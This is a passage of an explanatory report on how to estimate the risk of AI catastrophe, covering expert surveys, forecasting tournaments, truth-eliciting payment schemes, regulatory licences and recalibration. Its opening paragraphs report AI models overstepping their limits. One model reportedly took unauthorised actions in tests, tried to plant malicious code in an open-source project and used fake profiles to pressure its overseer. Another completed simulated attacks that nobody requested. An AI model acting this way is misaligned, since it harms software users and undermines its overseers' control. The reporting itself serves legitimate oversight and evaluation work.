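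Outside scrutiny has also revealed new facts. Anthropic found the transcripts showing the January breach while gathering material for METR. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions during one of its tests, after the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. An earlier letter from the Office of Rep. Casar describes the most serious case, in which the model reportedly tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake profiles to pressure the person overseeing it.

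The institute's tests of OpenAI's models point to a similar problem. The Next Web reported in September that in 29.2% of runs, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with its cyber filters off completed a simulated attack that nobody had requested. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Embedded evaluators could compare a developer's private drafts with what it publishes, and might notice a breach in less than seven months. How much the public learns from them will depend on whether they can publish their findings without the developer's permission.

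## What expert surveys and forecasting panels add

Developers seldom publish a probability for the harm their models might cause, but outside experts will usually give one when asked. These experts have no release to defend, and they can consider harms that no prediction market could pay out on, such as human extinction. But they haven't seen the developer's internal tests, and most lose nothing if they are wrong. Their answers also depend heavily on how the questions are asked.

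### Four ways to ask

| Design | Example | How it works | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-off survey | AI Impacts' surveys of machine-learning researchers | Each person answers once, alone | Nothing |
| Delphi study | The 2026 study of 272 experts described below | People answer, read each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise | Nothing directly, though good reasons may persuade others |
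| Tournament | The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 | Teams argue for months, and the organisers score their forecasts | Accuracy on questions that resolve soon, and persuasive reasons |
| Standing panel | The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP | The same people answer new questions again and again | A good record, for those who care about theirs |

One-off surveys reach the most people but collect the least information about each. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from advanced AI. Only 17% of the invited researchers replied, so the share of all those invited who held that view could have been anywhere from 8% to 91%.

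A Delphi study gives participants a chance to correct misunderstandings, but it may also lead them to agree just because others do. A tournament gives them a reason to think hard. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. Nobody could yet score answers about 2050 or 2100, so the tournament rewarded participants for predicting what the other forecasters would say.

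### The 2026 Delphi study

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey ran in three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all three. For each risk they knew about, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the period to September 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, such as the global collapse of democracy.

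The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments "do not implement additional AI-specific risk mitigations". In the other, they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts. The five risks with the highest average severity came out as follows:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
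| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 85%. But they overlap a great deal. For example, an AI-designed weapon could count under both of the top two headings. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn against inferring that it is high.

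The percentages are less alarming than they look, because the financial threshold is fairly easy to reach. Anterola and colleagues estimated losses of $67.9 billion a year from cybercrime assisted by one public model, and at that rate losses would pass $100 billion in about 18 months. The organisers had raised the threshold from $10 billion after a pilot, because some of the risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. An expert could therefore give "weapons and cyberattacks" a high probability while expecting a lot of fraud and no mass deaths.

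The published figures are also averages, and the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the average is 10.8% but the median is 2%. The Forecasting Research Institute usually reports medians, so comparing its figures with these averages can make similar groups appear to disagree.

The mix of respondents may also have skewed the results. Of 826 people whom the organisers invited directly or through colleagues, 163 completed the survey. Others nominated themselves. Everyone rated only their own areas of expertise, and people often specialise in a danger because it worries them. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, which they gave a 12% chance of causing catastrophe even with pragmatic efforts. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems, but say that their results agree with forecasting platforms to within an order of magnitude.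 That is a weak check, because estimates of 20% and 2% would count as agreeing.

The study is better evidence about which risks deserve attention than about how risky Model M is. Its figures cover every AI system in the world over five years, while Model M's developer needs an estimate for one model over one year, with a threshold of $1 billion.

### From a benchmark score to a chance of harm

Experts may do better with a narrower question. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, asked how much a model's score on a hacking test should change the estimated risk of an attack. Their scenario is a criminal group attacking a large American company, which they split into six parts:

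1. the number of groups
2. the attempts each group makes in a year
3. the chance of getting in by sending staff deceptive emails
4. the chance of creating and installing working malware
5. the chance of then stealing data or money, or collecting a ransom
6. the damage from a successful attack

The pilot covered only the malware step. Professional forecasters in another study had put its chance of success at 25% without AI. The experts then saw five puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. The puzzles were ordered by how long the fastest human team had needed, from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each puzzle, the experts estimated the chance that the malware step would succeed if that puzzle were the hardest one the criminals' model could solve.

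The experts thought that the models of 2024 would raise the chance from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model that could solve the hardest puzzles would raise it to 40–65%. The 2024 figure is now out of date, and the 40–65% range is probably more relevant to today's strongest models.

That range is wide largely because the organisers' two groups of experts disagreed. For a puzzle that had taken people about four hours, the final answers were 55%, 60% and 60% in one group, and 33% and 33% in the other. The more worried group thought that many criminals lack technical skill, so a capable model would help them a lot. The other group thought that real attacks are much messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well.

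To see how much this matters, suppose 20 criminal groups each make five attempts a year. They get in 10% of the time, complete the theft in 40% of the cases where the malware works, and cause $50 million of damage when they succeed. These values are invented. Only the malware step comes from the study:

| | No AI | Less worried group | More worried group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the malware step succeeds | 25% | 33% | 58% |
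| Successful attacks per year | 1.00 | 1.32 | 2.32 |
| Expected damage per year | $50 million | $66 million | $116 million |
| Damage added by AI | – | $16 million | $66 million |

Both groups had seen the same test results, but one group's estimate of the added damage is four times the other's. A more precise benchmark score wouldn't resolve this difference, because the experts disagree about what the score means. The true figure could also be higher than both estimates, since AI can write the deceptive emails and attract more criminals.

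The organisers told the experts to assume that the criminals had full access to the model's abilities. If safeguards deny that access to half of them, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 58% + 0.5 × 25% = 41.5%, because criminals without AI still succeed 25% of the time. The expected damage is then $83 million. Halving 58% to 29% would wrongly assume that the criminals who are denied access never succeed.

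Only seven experts answered every question in the pilot, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misread the questions. The experts had 15 minutes per puzzle, including five for discussion, and some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles got harder. In the more worried group, one expert moved from 40% to 55% after hearing the others. Answers that move together like this amount to fewer independent opinions than there are experts.

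In their later methodology paper, Murray and colleagues extend this approach to the whole chain. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a distribution of total damage. Few people know both AI and a particular kind of crime, so the researchers also explore using language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. That would make the method much cheaper, but repeated estimates from one model wouldn't be as independent as estimates from different experts.

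### Why forecasters disagree

In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first. Its 11 members' estimates ranged from 3% to 91.5%. Metaculus's figure for an AI catastrophe was about 2–2.5%.

The tournament that year produced a similar gap. Saeri and colleagues cite the AI experts' median estimate of a roughly 3% chance that AI causes human extinction this century, while Lohn cites the superforecasters' median of 0.38%.

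Selection explains some of these differences. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Samotsvety published a separate figure of 14% for the five members who had not been heavily involved in the movement before they joined. Using that figure reduces the gap with Metaculus from about elevenfold to sixfold, though the five might still have picked up their colleagues' views.

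Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen, could also have affected the estimates. The tournament's background material listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. Members of the public were so sensitive to such cues that their median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers changed how they presented the question. But the superforecasters had the same list as the experts and their final estimates were far below those on it, so anchoring can't be the main reason the two groups differed.

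Forecasters also differed in how much effort they made. Samotsvety's members discussed a long report on AI takeover over several weeks, and one of its founders guessed that fewer than a fifth of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done comparable reading. Some tournament participants recalled teammates who barely joined the discussion, or who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Careless answers are a good reason to discount a forecast, but long study of one side's best argument does not always improve one, because it can also make people overconfident.

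The headline probabilities are hard to compare because the questions cover different outcomes. Samotsvety's question was about AI taking control, while Metaculus's series was about a collapse in the world's population. An AI could take over without killing most people, so Samotsvety's probability should be higher. The Delphi study's 21.5% by 2030 is far above the comparable figures from earlier tournaments, which were between 0.01% and 0.35%. But the study's threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion, and the tournaments required about 800 million deaths.

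Another possibility is that the groups mainly disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. The tournament's organisers tested this by asking people to suppose that, by 2070, cheap AI could do all human work:

| Median chance of extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI extinction risk, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% |
| If AI can do all human work by 2070 | 1% | 6% |

The top row differs from the figures above because it covers only people who answered this follow-up survey. The supposition reduced the gap from ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do, or what people could do about it, rather than when it would arrive.

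Lohn describes a later study with an even larger gap: a "concerned" group put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. The concerned group was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, and the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. Better wording and more careful reading won't settle this disagreement. Because the two groups' estimates are so far apart, a panel's average also depends on how many people of each kind the organisers happened to invite.

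### The record so far

Forecasters have mostly underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. According to an early estimate, GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, cost about $60 million to train. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert on its LEAP panel was substantially underestimating progress.

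Early results like these are somewhat unfair to sceptics, because a forecast that is too low is proved wrong as soon as one company exceeds it, while one that is too high can't be proved wrong until the deadline. Judging both groups after most of their questions have resolved would be fairer.

The institute's study of human-caused epidemics shows how a mistake about AI capabilities can affect an estimate of harm. Its experts put the yearly risk of such an epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists. Anyone who holds both views can give AI at most a 20% chance of reaching that level in the period, because 20% × 1.5% is already 0.3%. Group medians needn't follow this rule exactly. Most of the experts expected AI to match such a team only after 2030, but the institute later reported that OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already done so.

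Someone using the study today should therefore start from 1.5%, not 0.3%. But this corrects only the mistake about timing. Whether 1.5% is right depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic, what else they would need and how governments would respond. Knowing a lot about AI progress is of limited help with those questions, and nobody has a track record of answering them for AI-assisted attacks.

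Forecasts of uplift trials, in which novices attempt laboratory work with or without AI, can be checked within months, and success in a laboratory is closer to real harm than a test score is. But it is still far from an attack. The forecasts that Parry and colleagues collected didn't rise in proportion to novices' success, and a forecaster who predicted a trial perfectly could still be badly wrong about how much the result adds to the risk of an outbreak.

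For Model M, it would make sense to test what the model can do and ask experts only about what the tests don't measure. A question such as "given these test results, what is the chance of a billion-dollar incident within a year?" doesn't require experts to guess how capable the model is.

### Whether to ask for a single probability

Lohn thinks much of the disagreement comes from forcing experts to express two things in one number: which way the evidence points and how much of it there is. He proposes that an expert divide 100% into three parts, namely certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then

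*p* = C / (C + N)

This makes it possible for people to share more common ground than their probabilities suggest. The following answers would reproduce the 250-fold gap between the sceptics and the concerned group:

| | C | N | I | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% |

The two agree on how weak the evidence for a catastrophe is but differ over how much evidence there is against it. We don't know whether the real groups thought this way, because nobody asked them, and Lohn himself suspects that they also disagreed about the evidence for a catastrophe.

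The distinction also changes how two forecasts combine. Suppose two independent experts give 15% and 20% for a catastrophe. If they assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, one standard method of combining the forecasts gives 4.2%, because both experts have supplied strong evidence against a catastrophe and that evidence adds up. If the remainders represent only ignorance, the same method gives 32%, because neither expert has offered any evidence against a catastrophe.

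There are good reasons not to replace probabilities with this system. Lohn admits that different methods of combining the answers can give strange and conflicting results, and that experts have had more practice with probabilities. The formula for *p* also leaves out I, so using it means assuming that the missing evidence would look like the existing evidence. In the table, the concerned expert's 25% is based on 0.2% of what she would need to know. If she split her ignorance evenly between the two outcomes instead, her probability would be about 50%.

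Someone deciding on a release also has to act as if the risk were above or below some level. Suppose releasing Model M would bring $30 million of benefits, and the only cost is the possible $1 billion incident. Releasing it is worthwhile if the probability of the incident is below 3%. A range of 0.1% to 2% is therefore enough to decide without a single estimate, but a range of 0.1% to 30% isn't, because it includes values on both sides of 3%. A developer that releases the model anyway is acting as if the probability were below 3%, even if nobody writes that down.

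Murray and colleagues made a related case for numerical risk estimates before Lohn's paper appeared. A regulator can compare a numerical estimate with a limit and later check it against events, which is impossible with a verbal risk level.

Lohn would keep the single number and add only his two questions about the strength of the evidence. Two experts might both give Model M a 2% chance of an incident, one with 98% certainty that no incident will happen and the other with 90% ignorance. If the developer had to decide today, either estimate would justify release. But the second is a much stronger reason to delay and run more tests, since new evidence could easily move it above 3%.

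## How to reward honest estimates when the outcome may never be known

Survey organisers can't use a proper scoring rule to reward honest answers until they know what happened. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways of paying for honest answers without knowing the outcome.

Some outcomes come too late for a promised reward to provide much incentive. At 5% interest, a promise of $100 in 2100 is worth less than $3 today. If a catastrophe would leave nobody to score forecasts, a forecaster faces a Brier penalty only if it doesn't happen. Her penalty for stating a probability *p* is then *p*², so she does best by stating zero whatever she believes. Nobody can observe uplift directly, because that would require comparing the world with the model to the same world without it.

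Scoring works even if the chance of checking the answer is small, as long as that chance doesn't depend on the outcome. A developer could ask experts to predict the results of ten expensive laboratory trials, run one chosen at random and pay them for their accuracy on it. Lehmann advises using the cleverer methods only for questions that no affordable trial could settle.

### Bayesian Truth Serum

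Drazen Prelec of MIT proposed Bayesian Truth Serum in 2004. Each person on a panel gives her own answer to a multiple-choice question and predicts what share of the panel will choose each answer. If she chooses answer *k*, her score is

score = ln(*x<sub>k</sub>* / *m<sub>k</sub>*) + α Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *x<sub>j</sub>* ln(*y<sub>j</sub>* / *x<sub>j</sub>*)

Here *x<sub>j</sub>* is the share of the panel that chose answer *j*, *y<sub>j</sub>* is the share she predicted would choose it, and *m<sub>k</sub>* is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for the answer she chose. The organisers set the positive weight α.

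The part before the plus sign is the information score, which is positive if her answer is more common than the panel predicted. The part after it is the prediction score, which is zero if she predicted the shares perfectly and negative otherwise.

The reason for rewarding "surprisingly common" answers is that people treat their own opinions as evidence of what others think. Someone who has seen alarming evidence about a model will suspect that others have seen it too. She will therefore predict more alarm on the panel than her unalarmed colleagues do, which puts her prediction above the panel's average.

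Suppose the organisers ask 100 experts whether the chance that Model M contributes to a billion-dollar incident is above 1%. The experts all start out thinking the model is equally likely to be sound or dangerous. Half of them will see alarming evidence if it is dangerous, and a tenth will if it is sound. An alarmed expert then puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 83% and predicts that 43% of the panel will say Yes. An unalarmed expert puts the chance at 36% and predicts that 24% will say Yes.

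If the model is dangerous and everyone is honest, 50% say Yes, compared with a mean prediction of 32%. Each Yes earns ln(0.50/0.324) = 0.43 and each No earns −0.27. If the model is sound, only 10% say Yes, so each Yes earns −0.95 and each No earns 0.20. Weighting these scores by what each expert believes gives her expected information score:

| | If she says Yes | If she says No |
|---|---|---|
| Alarmed expert | 0.20 | −0.19 |
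| Unalarmed expert | −0.45 | 0.03 |

Both do best by being honest. The alarmed expert should say Yes even though she expects most of the panel to say No. If the organisers had paid people for agreeing with the majority, she would have kept her evidence to herself.

The result depends on assumptions that rarely hold. The experts must start from the same beliefs, differ only in one piece of evidence, and expect each other to be honest. The panel must also be large, and probabilities must be split into a few ranges for people to choose from. In a study of long-term energy prices, Lehmann found that experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11–25% would have received a high score, as would those who predicted 51% or more, but those who predicted 26–50% would have received a negative one. No sensible measure of accuracy could rank the middle forecast below both of the others.

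### A government fee set by survey

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes using Bayesian Truth Serum to price the risk of disasters too large for any insurer. Developers would have to buy cover from the government for each large training run. A companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), would leave smaller catastrophes to private insurers and make cover compulsory, as it is for American nuclear plants. The government also covered those plants against larger losses, but it based its fee on a plant's maximum power, so an operator couldn't lower the fee by running the plant more safely.

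Trout wants the fee to follow the risk:

1. A government agency estimates how much damage various AI disasters would do.
2. At regular intervals, perhaps yearly, it asks a panel how likely each disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. Most of the panel are independent experts, but developers must take part if they want to train a large model before the next survey.
3. The agency pays the panel by Bayesian Truth Serum.
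4. It sets the fees from the damage and the panel's probabilities.

Developers benefit from a low fee. Trout's first remedy is to make the payments for honesty much larger. Suppose a developer's Yes in the example above would add $20 million to its fee. If the developer is alarmed, it can expect to score 0.39 points more by telling the truth, so the agency would have to pay more than $51 million per point. At that rate, an honest expert who said Yes would owe about $48 million if the model turned out to be sound, so the agency would have to use a much lower rate for independent experts than for developers.

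Trout's other remedy is to leave a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. This is cheaper and seems better, though the answer would still affect its rivals' fees. Trout counts that as an advantage, because if developers secretly agreed to play down the risk, each could gain by breaking the agreement and making its rivals pay more. But the same motive could lead a developer to exaggerate the risk. Leaving developers' answers out of every fee would remove the temptation to play down the risk or exaggerate it, but the fees would then lose the private information that was the reason for asking developers.

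#### Collusion

If the model in the example is dangerous, 50 of the 100 experts would honestly say Yes. Suppose 17 of them secretly agree to say No, while everyone's predictions stay the same. The share saying Yes falls to 33%, which lowers the fee and makes the false answer, No, pay slightly more than Yes.

Trout would fine colluders heavily, reward whistleblowers and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumber developers. Trout would also ban participants from surveying experts shortly before the government does, because people would otherwise predict the panel's answers from the earlier survey instead of from their own evidence. That ban would be hard to make effective because outsiders also publish surveys of AI experts, and everyone on the panel could read them.

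#### Shared error

Experts can all be wrong without colluding. Suppose everyone on the panel trusts a system card that missed Model M's flaw. All 100 say No and predict that everyone else will too, so everyone scores zero. They would have scored the same if the model had been sound. Bayesian Truth Serum pays experts to report their beliefs honestly, but it gives the agency no way to discover that those beliefs are wrong. An independent test of the model would do more to correct such an error than any payment to the panel.

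#### Experiments with money

Researchers have often used Bayesian Truth Serum to pay people, but most of these experiments didn't test the mechanism. The researchers told participants that honest answers would earn the most but didn't explain how the scoring worked. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", because it would work just as well without the mechanism if people believed the claim.

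Telling people that honesty pays best does make them somewhat more honest. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to donate real money gave 44% of their earnings. People who were only asked what they would give said 77%, but those who were also told that honesty paid best said 47%. In another of their experiments, participants weren't told this but saw their scores after each question. They gradually stopped claiming to recognise made-up names, which is weak evidence that the scoring itself works.

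People can also learn to cheat when they play repeatedly. In a 2014 experiment with peer prediction, a simpler relative of Bayesian Truth Serum, online workers quickly learned to coordinate on false reports that paid more. Workers who received a flat fee were more truthful. A later experiment used a betting version, in which the value of a bet depended on how many other people made it. Its participants did more unpaid work to gather evidence than people without an incentive, but less than people who could bet on the truth.

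Trout thinks the available studies agree with the theory but wants more tests. Lehmann concludes that nobody should rely on these mechanisms in policy or business yet. That caution seems right for a fee worth millions, because a survey participant may accept an assurance that honest answers earn more, but a developer would hire someone to check. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* lists political forecasting among the method's uses, in work linked to a project funded by an American intelligence agency, but Trout's fee is still only a proposal.

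### Reciprocal scoring

For its questions about the distant future, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used a simpler method, described in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). The method divides forecasters with good records into two groups that don't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer her forecast is to the other group's median.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains why rewarding forecasters for agreeing with each other might produce accurate forecasts. If everyone expects the others to aim for the truth, the truth is the natural answer to agree on. But people can also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three agree. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million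 after careful modelling. In each case, anyone who changed their answer while the others kept theirs would lose the prize.

Karger and colleagues propose including someone like Anna, who always does the careful work, and telling the others that such a person is taking part. If the others believe that careful work leads everyone to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too.

#### When forecasters conform

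This solution fails if a forecaster thinks the others will get the answer wrong. In Karger and colleagues' model, a forecaster cares about the truth and about the prize. Her best forecast is a weighted average:

forecast = (*a* × her own estimate + *b* × what she expects the others to say) / (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* measures how much she cares about being right and *b* the size of the prize. If everyone's evidence is unbiased, she expects the others' estimates to match her own, so the formula gives her honest estimate. But suppose she believes that Model M has a 10% chance of causing an incident and expects the others to say 2%. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 4 she will report 3.6%, and with *b* = 9 she will report 2.8%. A larger prize encourages more effort when forecasters trust each other's judgement, but when they don't, it moves their reports closer to what they expect others to say.

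Private information causes the same problem. Karger and colleagues reply that in a large group somebody else will probably find it. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or 0.5%. This argument works for published articles but not for the result of a developer's unpublished test. Outsiders have almost no chance of finding that result, so a forecaster who knew of it would earn more by ignoring it.

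Forecasters might also be lazy, or arrange their answers with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues suggest prizes for good written reasoning, anonymous teams and more than two groups. These measures make cheating harder, but they don't help a forecaster who is right when everyone else is wrong.

Skill at predicting others' views is also ambiguous evidence of good judgement. In the tournament, the fifth of superforecasters who were best at it put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters as a whole. They may have been better forecasters, but sceptics may also find it easier to guess what a sceptical group thinks.

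Asking people separately for their own belief and for their prediction of the other group's answers would at least keep disagreements visible. But only the prediction would earn money, so the organisers would again have to rely on goodwill for honest reports of people's own beliefs, which are what they want.

#### The test with $100 prizes

Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring on ten questions about things like the weather, oil prices and Covid cases, all of which would be answered within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. In one, the five most accurate forecasters won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to the five whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. In the third, the control group, they went to five people drawn at random.

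| How people won | Median error (lower is better) | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to the truth | −0.53 | 41 minutes |
| Closest to the superforecasters | −0.52 | 44 minutes |
| By lottery | −0.34 | 37 minutes |

The errors are standardised so that the control group's mean is zero. Matching the superforecasters worked as well as aiming for the truth by this measure, but slightly worse by one that also covered how uncertain people said they were.

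Lehmann points out that the experiment wasn't really reciprocal. The 17 superforecasters were competing to predict the real outcomes accurately, so participants had good reason to treat their forecasts as a stand-in for the truth. The experiment doesn't show what happens when neither group's forecasts will ever be checked against an outcome, as with AI catastrophes.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen strong forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how American policies would affect Covid deaths. The teams largely agreed, and Karger and colleagues think their ranking of the policies holds up in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under a policy the government didn't adopt, and two teams that read the same news could agree on a wrong answer. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock nevertheless propose using the method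 more widely, including to judge which measures would reduce risk most. It seems best suited to questions where all the forecasters have the same evidence and the main danger is that they won't bother to study it.

### Making developers bet on their test results

A regulator can observe how a model does in tests even when it can't observe a catastrophe. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a developer pay a fee to enter the market and choose a licence from a menu. Each licence limits what the developer may earn, depending on the test results. The regulator designs the menu so that a developer whose model breaks the rules can't expect to recover the fee with any licence, while a developer that complies can expect a profit with at least one. Developers who know that their models break the rules should then stay out of the market, without the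 regulator having to see inside any model.

One version works like a series of bets. The limit starts at the fee, and after each test the regulator multiplies it by

1 + λ(*h* − τ)

where *h* is 1 if the model blocks an attack and 0 if it doesn't, τ is the share of attacks that a compliant model must exceed, and λ is the size of the bet, which the developer chooses. Suppose the fee is $10 million, τ is 90%, λ is 1 and there are 20 independent tests. Each blocked attack raises the limit by 10%, and each successful one cuts it by 90%.

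| Share of attacks the model blocks | Chance that it blocks all 20 | Expected limit on earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | $1.2 million |
| 90% | 12% | $10 million |
| 98% | 67% | $46.6 million |

The regulator can also infer what the developer believes from its bet. A developer that wants its limit to grow as fast as possible over many tests should choose λ = 0.89 if it thinks the model blocks 98% of attacks, and 0.56 if it thinks 95%. But a developer that cares only about the average payoff would bet the maximum in both cases, so the regulator would also have to know the developer's attitude to risk.

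The licences deter only developers who know how bad their models are. In his paper on liability, Trout warns that the most successful developers may be those that most underestimate the risks, and an overconfident developer would willingly pay the fee. A developer might also accept a loss on the licence if releasing the model raised its share price enough to make up for it.

#### Why mixtures of failing models matter

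Singh and colleagues prove that a menu can keep out every non-compliant developer and admit every compliant one only if the set of non-compliant evidence distributions is closed and convex. An evidence distribution gives the probability of each test result for a given model. "Convex" means that any mixture of two failing distributions also fails. "Closed" means that borderline cases fail. For example, a rule would have to require a model to block more than 90% of attacks, rather than at least 90%.

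To see why convexity matters, suppose a regulator has a checklist with two requirements. In tests that mix requests about hacking and biology, a model must give dangerous hacking help in less than 5% of its answers, and dangerous biological help in less than 5%. A developer has two models that both fail:

| | Dangerous hacking help | Dangerous biological help | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 8% | 0% | Fails |
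| Model B | 0% | 8% | Fails |
| Each request goes to A or B at random | 4% | 4% | Passes |

The mixture passes although 8% of the answers are still dangerous. The developer hasn't improved either model.

The regulator can't fix this by adjusting the licences. If a licence pays according to one randomly chosen test result, the expected payment for the mixture is the average of the payments for A and B. If a developer can't recover the fee with either A or B, a developer with the mixture can't either, and nor can an honest developer whose single model has rates of 4% and 4%. The regulator must either exclude the honest developer or admit one with a failing model.

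A long record of results would distinguish an honest model with rates of 4% and 4% from A or B alone, but not from the mixture of the two, which would produce the same record.

The problem arises because a model fails the checklist if it fails any one requirement. Each requirement defines a convex set of failing models, but the union of these sets usually isn't convex. The same is true of rules about a model's accuracy on whichever group of people it serves worst.

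Singh and colleagues suggest treating every mixture of failing models as failing. In the example, this means that less than 5% of all answers may be dangerous. This rule stops the trick, but it also excludes a model whose two rates are both 3%, which the checklist allows. A limit of 10% on all dangerous answers would admit every model that meets the checklist, but it would also admit A and B. The regulator has to decide which mistake is worse, and for catastrophic harms it is probably better to exclude some good models.

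#### Computer experiments only

Singh and colleagues tested the licences in simulations and on standard datasets, without real money. In one simulation, a developer mixed three forbidden distributions equally. It obtained a profitable licence when the regulator checked against each of the three separately, but not when the regulator also banned their mixtures.

Another experiment compared two models on photographs of birds. One relied too much on the background, for example by treating water as a sign of a waterbird, and the other had been trained not to. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, the better model's licence rose to the cap, while the worse model's never recovered the fee. The developers in these experiments were programs whose quality the researchers already knew, so the results don't show whether a real company would judge its own model well enough to avoid paying the fee for a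 bad one.

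## How to calibrate each source

Paying forecasters to report what they believe doesn't correct mistakes in those beliefs. A forecaster may sincerely and repeatedly say 20% for events that happen only 10% of the time. Recalibration means measuring this bias on resolved questions, then correcting new forecasts for it.

### Fitting stated probabilities to outcomes

The usual formula works with the logit of a probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the logarithm of its odds:

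logit(*p*′) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*)

Here *p* is the stated probability and *p*′ the corrected one. An analyst chooses the *a* and *b* that best fit past outcomes. A negative *a* lowers every probability, which suits a source whose probabilities tend to be too high. A *b* above 1 pushes probabilities away from 50%, which suits an underconfident source, and a *b* below 1 pulls them towards 50%, which suits an overconfident one. Setting *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

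Suppose the exchange that lists the contract on Model M has this record:

| Price | Contracts settled | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cents | 100 | 10 |
| 50 cents | 100 | 40 |

The logit of 50% is zero, so the second row gives *a* = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. The first row then gives *b* = (−2.20 + 0.41)/(−1.39) = 1.29. The logit of 4% is −3.18, so the corrected logit for Model M is −0.41 − 1.29 × 3.18 = −4.51, which is a probability of 1.1%. This correction already includes the usual effects of interest and fees on prices, so adjusting for those separately would count them twice.

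The 1.1% is much less certain than it looks. If 7 of the first 100 events had happened, the formula would give 0.4%, and if 13 had happened, it would give 2.1%. Chance alone often produces differences of that size. At a price of 20 cents, the corrected probability would range only from 7% to 13%, but at 4 cents the highest estimate would be about five times the lowest.

Real records are larger but have the same weakness. In *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, Le (2026) fitted this formula to trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that the right correction depended heavily on the subject. On Kalshi, a price of 75 cents corresponded to a probability of about 89% in politics but 69% in weather. More than a month before settlement, *b* ranged from 0.96 for entertainment to 1.74 for sports. If we ignore *a*, Model M's price of 4 cents becomes 4.5% with the first value and 0.4%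 with the second.

Nobody knows which of these subjects AI harm resembles, and Le's model predicted poorly for subjects left out of the data. The analysis also excluded prices below 5 cents, so it provides no direct evidence about a price of 4 cents. Even a single subject may need several corrections. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's sports prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but much less so near expiry.

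### Why there are too few events to check a 1% forecast

Suppose a source has given a 1% probability to each of many unrelated events and none has happened. After 100 forecasts, this proves little, because a source that is exactly right would have the same record 37% of the time. It takes about 300 forecasts without an event to reject a true rate of 1% at the usual 5% level, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is just under 0.05. If one event happens, it takes about 470.

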